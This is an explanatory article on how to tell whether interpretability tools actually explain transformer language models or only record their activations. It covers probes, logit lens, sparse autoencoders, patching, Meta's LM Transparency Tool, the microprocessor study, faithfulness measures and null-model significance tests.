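# How to judge whether an interpretability tool explains a transformer or only measures it

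## What diagnostic tools record inside a transformer

Interpretability research studies how a trained model turns its inputs into its outputs. Much of it concerns transformers, the neural networks behind GPT, Claude, Llama and most other large language models. Engineers write the training program, but training itself sets the billions of numerical weights that determine what the model does, and nobody can tell from looking at those weights why the model answers as it does. So researchers build tools that record what happens inside a model while it processes a text, or that change something inside and track the output. A tool can display a lot without explaining anything, though its makers and the press often present it as a view into the model's workings. Judging whether it explains anything takes some knowledge of what there is to display.

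### One prompt, from text to prediction

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use the prompt "Rome is in", which a model should continue with "Italy". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose that each of the three words makes one token. The model looks up a vector for each token, and from then on every token position carries a vector that each layer reads from and adds to: the residual stream. A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and their effect on the stream at any one position is plain addition:

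vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention block comes first, and the feed-forward block works from the stream with the attention output already in it.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads working in parallel. At the position of "in", a head computes a query vector from the stream there and a key vector from the stream at each position so far. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts the scores into attention weights, here three positive numbers that sum to 1. The head then adds to the stream at "in" a weighted sum of transformed vectors from "Rome", "is" and "in". For the model to predict "Italy", a head has to move information about Rome to the last position. A tool can record the attention weights, each head's output, and each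 token's contribution to that output.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix and applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, which gives the activation of one neuron. Each neuron has a fixed output vector. The block scales these vectors by their neurons' activations and adds their sum to the stream. Tools can record each neuron's value before and after the non-linear function.

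After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "in" by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a logit is meaningful only relative to other logits. If the logit for "Italy" is 2 higher than the logit for "France", "Italy" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the two logits are.

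The final vector is a sum, so a researcher who treats the model's normalisation steps as fixed can split the logit for "Italy" into the amounts that each head and neuron added. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. It counts only what a component adds directly to the output, so an early head that moves information about Rome for later neurons to use may score close to zero.

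Researchers call all these internal numbers activations, and software can log every one of them without noise, as often as anyone likes.

### The main families of tools

An attention map is a grid of one head's attention weights, with a row for each position and a column for each position it draws on. The weights leave out how large the vectors they multiply are, even though they look like an explanation of which word came from which. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers generally regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations, meaning that they don't accurately reflect what the model computes.

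The logit lens, which nostalgebraist proposed in a 2020 blog post, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers, so a user can track how a token such as "Italy" moves up the ranking from layer to layer. In some models, the tokens the lens returns make little sense.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. High accuracy on sentences not used in training is evidence that the activations carry the information, but it doesn't establish whether the model uses it.

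Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because single neurons are mostly poor units of analysis. A typical neuron responds to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that researchers take to stand for something. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand directions exactly at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, and the overlap does little harm if the features rarely occur together. Small models trained on synthetic data represent features this way when the features are rare.

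A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate the features packed together in an activation vector. It converts the vector into a much longer list of units, then rebuilds the vector from them. Its training penalises both the error of the rebuilt vector and the total activation of the units, which pushes most units to zero on any given input. People or another language model then label each unit based on the inputs that activate it, but the training doesn't test whether those labels are correct.

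Activation patching alters the run instead of recording it. In Ferrando and colleagues' illustration, a researcher runs "Paris is in", stores the output of one feed-forward block, and uses it to replace the same block's output while the model processes "Rome is in". The prediction changes from "Italy" to "France". This change is evidence that the prediction depends on the block's output, and recording alone cannot provide that evidence.

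### Meta's LM Transparency Tool

The LM Transparency Tool, open-source software that researchers at Meta and two universities released in 2024, combines several of these methods in one interface. For a chosen sentence, the program runs the model once and stores the residual stream before and after every block, each block's output, the attention weights, the separate output of each head, and the neurons' activations. These records cover nearly every step in the example that goes from "Rome is in" to "Italy".

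The display is a graph, with token positions side by side and layers stacked above them. It shows only the connections whose importance for the selected prediction exceeds a threshold the user can adjust. Clicking a connection shows the heads responsible for it, with an attention map and a second map of how much each token contributed. Clicking a feed-forward block lists the neurons that contributed most, and clicking a point in the stream shows the logit lens at that point and the tokens that the last block promoted or suppressed. One example in the paper uses OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on a sentence about a war that began in 1732. A feed-forward block in layer 10 raises the scores of numbers above 32, which fits a prediction that the war ended after it started.

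Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, claim that earlier tools covered isolated parts of a model's computation, whereas theirs is "designed to make the entire prediction process transparent". Yet the display is useful mainly because it hides most of the computation. They describe the tool's purpose more modestly, as helping researchers generate or validate hypotheses more quickly. Its usefulness therefore depends heavily on the importance scores that decide what stays on the screen. The tool calculates these scores from the recorded vectors, without patching, by a method that two of the team had published earlier. By their estimate, the method is about 100 times faster than typical patching, and it needs no contrasting prompt such as "Paris is in". It also avoids a known complication of patching, in which later components compensate for the one that a researcher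 has disturbed. But the paper reports no experiment on whether a prediction really depends on the components that the graph keeps.

Synced's *Unveiling the Black Box*, an article on an AI news site, follows the paper closely and reproduces its list of advantages almost word for word. Its closing paragraph describes the tool as "offering unprecedented transparency and usability". The paper never uses the word "unprecedented". It describes a design aim and compares it with a few named rivals, and Synced turned that aim into an unprecedented achievement. The paper does use the word "transparent", though, and the tool's name also suggests transparency.

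Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) used a later tool of the same kind, *InTraVisTo*, to study an error by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Asked to reverse the digits 13843234, the model answered 43234381, with the 8 and the 3 near the end swapped. In a grid of decoded activations, they found the correct 8 in the output of a feed-forward block four layers from the top, and they conjectured that the model had computed the right digit and then lost it. To test this, they inserted the vector for "8" into the stream and ran the model again. The output became 432348313, which has the digits in the right order but an extra 3 at the end. The grid gave them a place to look, but any support for the conjecture comes from the second run, and the extra digit leaves it doubtful.

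### Complete access to a microprocessor

The mainstream press has also treated seeing a model's computation as understanding it. Perrigo's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* (TIME, 2025) reports on a method from the AI company Anthropic for tracing circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out a behaviour. Perrigo contrasts blurry brain scans with neural networks, in which "every computational step is laid bare, waiting to be dissected". He is right about access, and with "waiting to be dissected" he concedes that the work remains to be done. The same article quotes Anthropic's own caveat that on short, simple prompts its method "only captures a fraction of the total computation", and that people need hours to make sense of the circuits it finds. The fraction refers to how much of the computation the method accounts for, since anyone with the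 weights can log all of it.

A well-known neuroscience study shows how wide that gap can be. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring accurately enough for a simulator to run games on it. Jonas and Kording recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and applied the standard analyses of neuroscience. Because engineers understand this chip completely, Jonas and Kording could check their results against how it actually works.

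| Analysis | What it turned up | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several distinct "types" | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Switching rate against the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences | The five examples shown have no direct relation to pixel brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Very weak in pairs, strong across the group | The transistors interact in very simple ways |
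| Activity averaged over regions of the chip | Rhythms particular to each region, much like brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality (whether one region's past helps to predict another's future) | Some true influences; in Pitfall, none from the accumulator to the registers | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that track the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real; neither reveals how the chip processes information |

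They also forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped exactly one game for 186. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, which one game happened to need during start-up and another did not. None of the analyses recovered what an engineering student learns about the chip: it fetches an instruction, decodes it, operates on its registers and repeats, using adders built from logic gates, which are built from transistors.

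Most of these analyses have counterparts in work on language models. Forcing a transistor on is similar to ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Plotting a transistor's activity against pixel brightness resembles labelling a neuron by the inputs that activate it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probing as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of reading brain scans.

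One objection to the analogy is that artificial networks are far easier to study than brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which concerns image networks, lists four advantages: researchers can record every neuron on millions of inputs, read every connection weight, alter any neuron at will, and all study the same network. But the simulated 6502 offered equivalents of all four, and the analyses still failed.

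A better objection is that Jonas and Kording did not control their inputs closely. They ran whole games, and only the opening seconds of each. They concede that their lesions would have meant more if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was executing, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. Language-model researchers have that kind of control over inputs. For example, "Paris is in" and "Rome is in" differ by one word, so a patch between them tests something much narrower than whether a game starts. The study is therefore stronger evidence against standard analyses of uncontrolled behaviour than against careful experiments on a system that is open to inspection.

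Recordings can also mislead researchers studying artificial neural networks. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at New York University, described an example in The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*. Her team found neurons in an image-recognition network that fired only when certain objects were present. When they traced the flow of information, they found that those neurons had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. Someone who only recorded the neurons' activity would have labelled them object detectors. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, had already argued that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard tools work and should try them on artificial networks first.

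Language models are harder to explain than the 6502 in one respect. People designed the 6502, so researchers can check a proposed "Donkey Kong transistor" against diagrams of the chip's named modules. No such diagrams exist for what a language model learns in training, and the model may not divide into parts that people have words for.

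## State what the tool is claimed to show

Readers have no diagrams to check a tool against, so they have to judge it by what its makers say it shows, and "visibility" is too vague to be wrong. Meta's LM Transparency Tool makes a prediction visible in the sense that it displays numbers the model computed, and unless the tool has a bug, no experiment could show otherwise. A claim is worth testing if a particular experimental result would force the tool's makers to withdraw it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such claims falsifiable. Drawing on an earlier critique of the field, it treats attention heatmaps and pictures of components as aids to intuition, which can help a researcher think without committing anyone to a testable claim.

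### Four levels of claim

Claims about interpretability tools come in four strengths. The weakest is that the tool reports a quantity the model computed, or one derived from such quantities by a fixed formula. A rerun is enough to check this. A stronger claim is that someone can decode information from the activations. To support this, researchers need successful predictions on data they did not use for fitting, and a comparison with guessing. A still stronger claim is that the model uses the information. Researchers then have to change the information inside the model and find that the output changes as expected. The strongest claim is that researchers know the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the model gets from input to output. That requires interventions on each proposed step, correct predictions for new inputs, and a reason to prefer this account to its rivals.

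Decoding information from a model does not by itself show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives two reasons. A model can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can also succeed by detecting something merely correlated with its target, as when a probe for part of speech relies on word frequency.

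Evidence that a model uses a part also doesn't establish the mechanism. Researchers can show that a behaviour depends on a part without learning what the part does, as with Jonas and Kording's transistors.

### One announcement, rewritten four times

Take an invented but typical announcement: "our per-layer entropy score reveals the model's uncertainty." Suppose that the tool applies the logit lens at each layer, turns the logits into probabilities p, and computes their entropy:

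H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. H measures how spread out the lens's prediction is. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, about 0.69 when two tokens share the probability equally, and about 10.8 when 50,000 tokens do.

Whether high entropy in the next-token probabilities amounts to uncertainty depends on what the tool's makers mean by "uncertainty". A model that continues "The capital of Italy is" may divide its probability among "Rome", "the" and "located", any of which can begin a true statement. High entropy would then reflect several ways of phrasing a fact that the model always gets right. So the makers need a definition that doesn't mention entropy. They could say that a model is uncertain about a factual question to the extent that its answers differ when someone asks it the question 20 times, with the usual random sampling of tokens.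 With that definition, their claim that the tool shows uncertainty could be proved wrong.

| Level | Rewritten claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | At layer 20, the logit-lens distribution for this prompt has an entropy of 2.3 | Someone repeats the calculation on the same model and prompt and gets another number |
| Decodable | Entropy at layer 20 predicts how much the model's answers to new questions will differ | The predictions are no better than guesses |
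| Used | What the score measures at layer 20 affects how often the model answers "I'm not sure" | Researchers edit the residual stream in a way they named beforehand, the entropy changes, and the model hedges as often as before |
| Mechanism known | Certain early heads register whether the model has facts about the person in the question, and certain later neurons read this and raise the logits of hedging words | Researchers block that path and the hedging survives, or a rival account fits all the results equally well |

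The tool's maker needs to name the edit beforehand because the tool computes the entropy outside the model, and perhaps no later layer computes anything like it. Many different changes to the residual stream would raise the entropy by the same amount but affect the answer differently. A maker who can choose among them afterwards can probably find one that makes the model hedge.

The layer-by-layer entropy curve depends partly on the decoding method. As Barez and colleagues explain, the logit lens assumes that a middle layer's vector is already in the format that the output layer expects. If it isn't, the mismatch may account for part of a high entropy at layer 6. The tuned lens, a later variant, corrects for this with a learned transformation at each layer, so it would give a different entropy for the same activations. But its training pushes every layer's decoded prediction towards the final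 output, which may hide intermediate steps. Both lenses usually show diffuse predictions in early layers and narrower ones later, but this pattern only describes what each lens decodes and doesn't show that the model is gradually reaching a decision.

### Plausible, faithful and useful

A curve that rises on hard questions and falls on easy ones would convince many people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use plausibility to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness to mean how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, engineers can train a separate text generator on explanations written by people and attach it to a model. Its explanations will sound right, but this training doesn't tie them to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg's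 worst case is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes it for the model's real reasons.

They conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Evaluators also shouldn't score explanations against the correct answers to the task, because a faithful tool has to explain the model's mistakes as well. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), describes plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, and the pursuit of it in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

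Whether a tool is useful is a separate question from whether its explanations are true. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, so they make better decisions. Yet every highlight is false as a statement about what mattered to the model.

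The entropy score could be useful in the same way. If it reliably flagged wrong answers, a company would have good reason to deploy it, whether or not the model used what the score measures. Its makers would have to show how many errors it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Those results would support the word "warns" in the announcement, but "reveals" would need other evidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Critics can therefore find a counterexample to almost any method. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to say how faithful a method is, for which tasks and for which inputs. A good statement of a claim includes these limits. For example, it might say that the claim holds for a particular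 model, on factual questions about people, within a given margin of error.

### What would happen if something changed

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), fits the two upper levels. On this account, to explain an outcome is to say how it would have been different if something else had been different. A falling barometer predicts storms, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't cause one, so the reading doesn't explain the weather. An entropy score that predicts wrong answers may likewise fail to explain them. Researchers can test this by intervening on the model to change the entropy and checking whether its answers change.

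It is tempting to hope for a shortcut, a number computed exactly from the model that would make the experiment unnecessary. Attribution methods are the best-known attempt. They give each part of an input, such as an applicant's income or a pixel of an X-ray, a score for its contribution to the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two attractive properties. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs:

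sum of the scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

When a model's output is a sum of functions of single inputs, a linear method gives each input a score that depends only on that input's function. Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

Even in a model with one input, a score that satisfies completeness can fail to show how sensitive the output is to that input. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline input of 0, and 1 at the actual input of 1. Completeness then requires a score of 1. One model's output might rise in a straight line through both points and keep rising. Another's might climb to 2 at an input of 0.5 and then fall steadily, passing through 1 at the actual input. Both models get the same score, but if the input increases to 1.1, the first output rises to 1.1 and the second drops to 0.8. A third model's output might return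 to exactly 0 at the actual input while changing steeply there, so its score would be 0 even though its output is very sensitive to the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version. They model the user as testing between two possibilities, for instance that the output rises with an input or that it falls. The test has to work for every model in the class. If the class is rich enough to include many piecewise linear functions, as classes of neural networks are, then no rule based only on complete and linear scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. In a clinical-trial analysis they quote, researchers took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measured result. That inference isn't valid in general.

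The theorem describes the worst case. It doesn't apply to linear models, for example, and it doesn't mean that the scores are misleading for every network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the scores failed on average, in a family of polynomial models and on eight standard datasets. They recommend defining the question and then answering it directly, by changing the input and running the model many times. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, which holds even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs together to avoid it.

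These theorems are about inputs, so they prove nothing about scores for a transformer's internal parts. But direct logit attribution has a similar weakness, because its scores can add up exactly even when an early head that matters has a score near zero.

### Choosing the question, the form and the error

Woodward's account leaves open which changes an explanation has to cover. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that no single explanation of a neural network is the correct one, because people want explanations for different purposes. Describing a model requires answers about activations as they normally occur. Predicting its behavior requires an explanation that carries over to new inputs, and controlling it requires knowing what interventions will do.

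The obvious worry is that makers will pick whichever standard their tool happens to meet. Méloux and colleagues answer that the freedom ends once a researcher has made three choices:

- the questions the explanation must answer, with a weight for each
- the forms the explanation may take, such as circuits, probes or causal graphs
- the measure of error between the model's true answer and the explanation's answer

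After that, which explanation is best is a matter of fact. It is the one with the lowest expected error:

L(e) = E[ D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e) ]

Here e is a candidate explanation, q is a question drawn at random according to the weights, D is the measure of error, and E[ ] is the average over questions. For the hedging example, the questions might be how often the model hedges after researchers remove each of three heads. Suppose the true rates are 10%, 60% and 30%, and an explanation predicts 20%, 50% and 30%. With equal weights and the absolute difference as the error, its expected error is (10 + 10 + 0) / 3, or about 7 percentage points. Another explanation of the allowed form is better if its expected error is lower.

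Two explanations may tie for the lowest error, leaving no evidence for choosing between them. A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation of the allowed form has the lowest expected error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a model with two parallel pathways, A and B, each sufficient for the behaviour. If the only test is whether a circuit can produce the behaviour by itself, a circuit made of A and one made of B both pass, and two research teams could publish contradictory findings.

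Asking more questions can distinguish between the tied accounts. Suppose researchers also ask what happens when they cut A, B, or both. The A-only account wrongly predicts that cutting A ends the behaviour, and the B-only account makes the same mistake about B. An account with two interchangeable pathways predicts all three results correctly, provided that the permitted explanations include it. So identifiability depends on the task as well as the model. Richer questions require more experiments, and permitting a wider range of explanations makes ties more likely.

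This also clarifies the difference between use and mechanism. Méloux and colleagues say the measured effect of intervening on a component is identifiable because the researcher has fully specified both the model and the intervention. The claim that the mechanism is in that component isn't identifiable, since another pathway might do the same job. They believe most common interpretability tasks fail the identifiability test, and they want researchers to report a range of explanations consistent with the data instead of just one. Their framework, which they call tentative, doesn't specify which questions to ask, but people can use it to criticize a toolmaker's choice of questions.

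### Eight measures of one property

Researchers who agree that an explanation should be faithful measure faithfulness in conflicting ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rebuilds eight of these measures from common parts: which altered inputs to try, how to evaluate the model's response to each, and how to combine the results. Two measures test whether an explanation's scores match or track changes in the output. Three test whether altering the inputs that the explanation ranks highest has a large effect. The other three test whether those inputs are enough to support the output, or whether altering the rest leaves the output unchanged.

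Shanklin and colleagues built a small example in which three of the measures each give the best score to a different explanation. The model has four inputs and gives an output of 20 when all are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity is the average squared gap between an explanation's scores and these drops. Sufficiency is the output lost when only the two highest-scored inputs remain, and comprehensiveness is the output lost when those two are removed.

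| Scores given to the four inputs | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The top row matches the single removals perfectly because it lists them. But inputs 1 and 2 alone keep only 1 of the 20 points, so the top row is the worst of the three at stating which inputs are enough to produce the output.

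Each of these measures correctly computes a different quantity, so Shanklin and colleagues reject the idea that better instruments would make them agree. They argue that only a definite claim can be accurate, and a list of scores isn't one. A reader can take it as a forecast of what each change would do, as a ranking, or as a selection of the inputs that matter. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

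How people use the explanation can narrow the choice. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a method related to SHAP, which divides the gap between the applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's among the contributing factors. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high use of available credit. Together these add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The method is a defensible way to divide responsibility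 among the factors, but it gives poor advice on what to fix. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, for example, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Their analysis covers measures that alter a fixed model's inputs, but not experiments that alter the model itself. The same ambiguity seems likely to affect those experiments. Barez and colleagues score separately whether a component is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient, which is much the same distinction as the one between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

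### Two checklists from 2026

Lee and colleagues want every interpretability claim to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They call a claim reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and the interpretation holds under small disturbances and on unfamiliar inputs, and predictive if it yields expectations about untested cases. Their example is an imagined translation model whose training data include no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el" in Spanish. It might detect doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it might detect men, in which case that neuron is no evidence of bias. Both readings fit the training data on every rerun, so telling them apart requires a new kind of input, such as a female doctor, for which their predictions differ.

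A position paper rates four families of methods on whether they are reproducible, falsifiable and predictive, and finds that none meets all three criteria. The ratings are summary judgements rather than experimental results. Attention maps fail all three criteria. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Probing passes only on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which route their predictions through concepts that experts have labelled, are rated falsifiable but not predictive.

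Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions and ways to measure each. Attribution faithfulness compares a tool's importance scores with the effects of interventions. Completeness is the share of the behaviour that the explanation accounts for, and stability is agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrases. Causal validity covers necessity, sufficiency and whether the effect is specific to the behaviour. For human interpretability, they suggest comparing how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour with and without the explanation.

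Stability and reproducibility largely coincide. The survey has no score for falsifiability, because that depends on how the claim is worded, but the tests of faithfulness and causal validity can't refute a claim that isn't falsifiable. Completeness adds to Lee and colleagues' three criteria, since a claim could meet all three and concern only 2% of what the model does. The survey has no separate dimension for prediction, and the closest it comes is the test of people's forecasts. Fazl Barez co-wrote both papers, so their overlap is weaker evidence of agreement in the field than it looks.

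The survey asks researchers to report all five dimensions, not just the favourable ones. It also acknowledges that other metrics could be equally appropriate, that pass marks may have no theoretical basis, and that results can depend on the task. The human test needs particular care because the invented system that highlighted punctuation when the model was wrong would improve people's guesses about whether an answer was right, even though its highlights would be random.

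## Check the result against chance

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the scans found areas of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. Méloux and colleagues named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after this study because they see the same kind of false discovery in work on neural networks.

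The error was not correcting for multiple comparisons. A scan divides the brain into many small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong when there is no real effect. By that standard, about 500 out of 10,000 voxels of noise will look significant. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each voxel would need a p-value below 0.000005.

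A transformer has many activations to search, so some can correlate with a property by chance. To see what an analysis would find in a network that had learned nothing, Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, an early transformer from Google. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, and looked for directions in those averages that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found some before correcting for the number of comparisons, but the correlations were probably too weak to remain significant after a correction. They also trained a simple probe on the random network's activations, and it predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than guessing.

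The probe's result has a different cause from the salmon's. Even a random network gives each token its own fixed vector, so "awful" enters as the same arbitrary vector every time. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that this vector tends to appear in bad ones. Correcting for multiple comparisons won't remove this result, because the information really is in the activations, but it would be a mistake to credit the network with working out the sentiment. So besides showing that a tool beats guessing, its makers need to know how well it does on a network that has learned nothing.

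### Rerunning the method on null models

Méloux and colleagues propose a test that works for any method whose results researchers can score:

1. Choose a null model, which is a version of the model or tool with the structure of interest destroyed.
2. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences, and compute it for the real model.
3. Build B null models and rerun the whole method on each, including any training.
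4. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed score) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe on the real model is right 80% of the time, and a researcher repeats the procedure on 20 random networks. If three of them reach 80% or more, the p-value is 4/21, or about 0.19. If none does, it is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The added 1 counts the real model. If the real model were no different from the 20 random ones, each of the 21 scores would be equally likely to be the highest, so the real model would beat all the others by luck one time in 21. Without the added 1, the formula would give that result a p-value of zero, which 20 comparisons can't justify.

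The formula limits false positives for any number of null models, but p can't get very small when there are only a few. With 20 random networks, p can't fall below about 0.048, however far the real model outscores them. Twenty networks are therefore enough for a single test at 0.05. Testing each of 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction requires a p of at most 0.05/12, or 1/240, which takes at least 239 random networks.

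The researcher can use fewer random networks by treating the search through the layers as part of the method. The score is then the accuracy at the best of the 12 layers, and the researcher picks the best layer for each random network too. This gives one p-value instead of 12, so 20 random networks are enough again. The invented entropy score's result for layer 20 would need a similar test if that layer was chosen by trying every layer and keeping the one that worked.

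Random weights wouldn't suit the claim about how much a model's answers differ, because a random network produces gibberish rather than answers to compare. A better null would keep the trained model and shuffle its results, pairing each question's entropy with the answers to a different question.

### Three probing experiments

Méloux and colleagues applied their test to three properties that probes can find in language models, with 100 null models for each.

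For sentiment, they trained a probe at every layer of BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than randomly initialised copies of BERT. The trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers, so it would be wrong to conclude that BERT computes nothing about sentiment. But the usual comparison with guessing would have supported a strong claim about every layer.

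Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict parts of speech from single tokens in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier researchers had found, and only those layers did significantly better than the random networks. Even there, the advantage over the random networks was much smaller than the advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. Many words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can do well by learning to identify the token. Méloux and colleagues stress that the other layers still contain part-of-speech information, but the comparison with random networks measures how much the trained model adds to it.

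The test also used too few null models for any layer to pass a Bonferroni correction. With 100 null models, the lowest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099, but the correction for 12 layers requires 0.0042. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict because it controls the expected share of false positives among the reported results. It would accept the middle layers if at least three of them had beaten all 100 random networks.

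Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that probes can read the coordinates of places from a language model's activations, which suggested that such models contain a kind of map. For their last experiment, Méloux and colleagues repeated one of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on Pythia-160m, a small open model. This time their null models kept the trained embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token, but had random weights in all the layers above.

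Each probe's score is R², the share of the variation in latitude and longitude that it predicts. A probe that does no better than always guessing the average location scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Probes on the embeddings alone scored about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered the score to about 0.38 by the last layer. Probes on the trained layers scored slightly higher than those on the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 times the random variation between null models.

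Chance can't account for the trained model's advantage, but the advantage is small. Much of the geography that a probe finds is already in the embeddings, before any layer has run. Training also shapes the embeddings, so this null measures only what the layers add, which may be much less than what the whole model learned.

### What each null destroys and keeps

The choice of null can make a result look strong or weak, so Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report which null they used. The table covers the nulls Méloux and colleagues list, with random layers above trained embeddings as a separate case.

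| Null | Destroys | Keeps | What a better score on the real model supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between activations and the property | The trained model and its activations | The property is decodable |
| All weights random | Everything learned in training | The architecture, and a fixed vector for each token | Training made the property easier to decode |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the layers learned | What the embeddings learned | The layers add something to the embeddings |
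| One block random | What that block learned | The rest of the model | The result depends on that block |
| Activations rotated at random | Any special role for single neurons | All distances and angles between activation vectors | Single neurons are meaningful units |
| Partly trained model | What later training added | What earlier training taught | The property became clearer late in training |

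Shuffling the labels is a weak test. The sentiment probe on a random BERT would pass it, since the words in a review do predict its tone. Control tasks, which give a probe meaningless labels to learn, are a related check. Random rotation is too strict a test for a linear probe. The probe can learn the rotated direction as easily as the original one, so it scores the same on both and even a genuine result fails. Rotation is a good null for claims about individual neurons, because each rotated "neuron" is an arbitrary mixture of the real ones.

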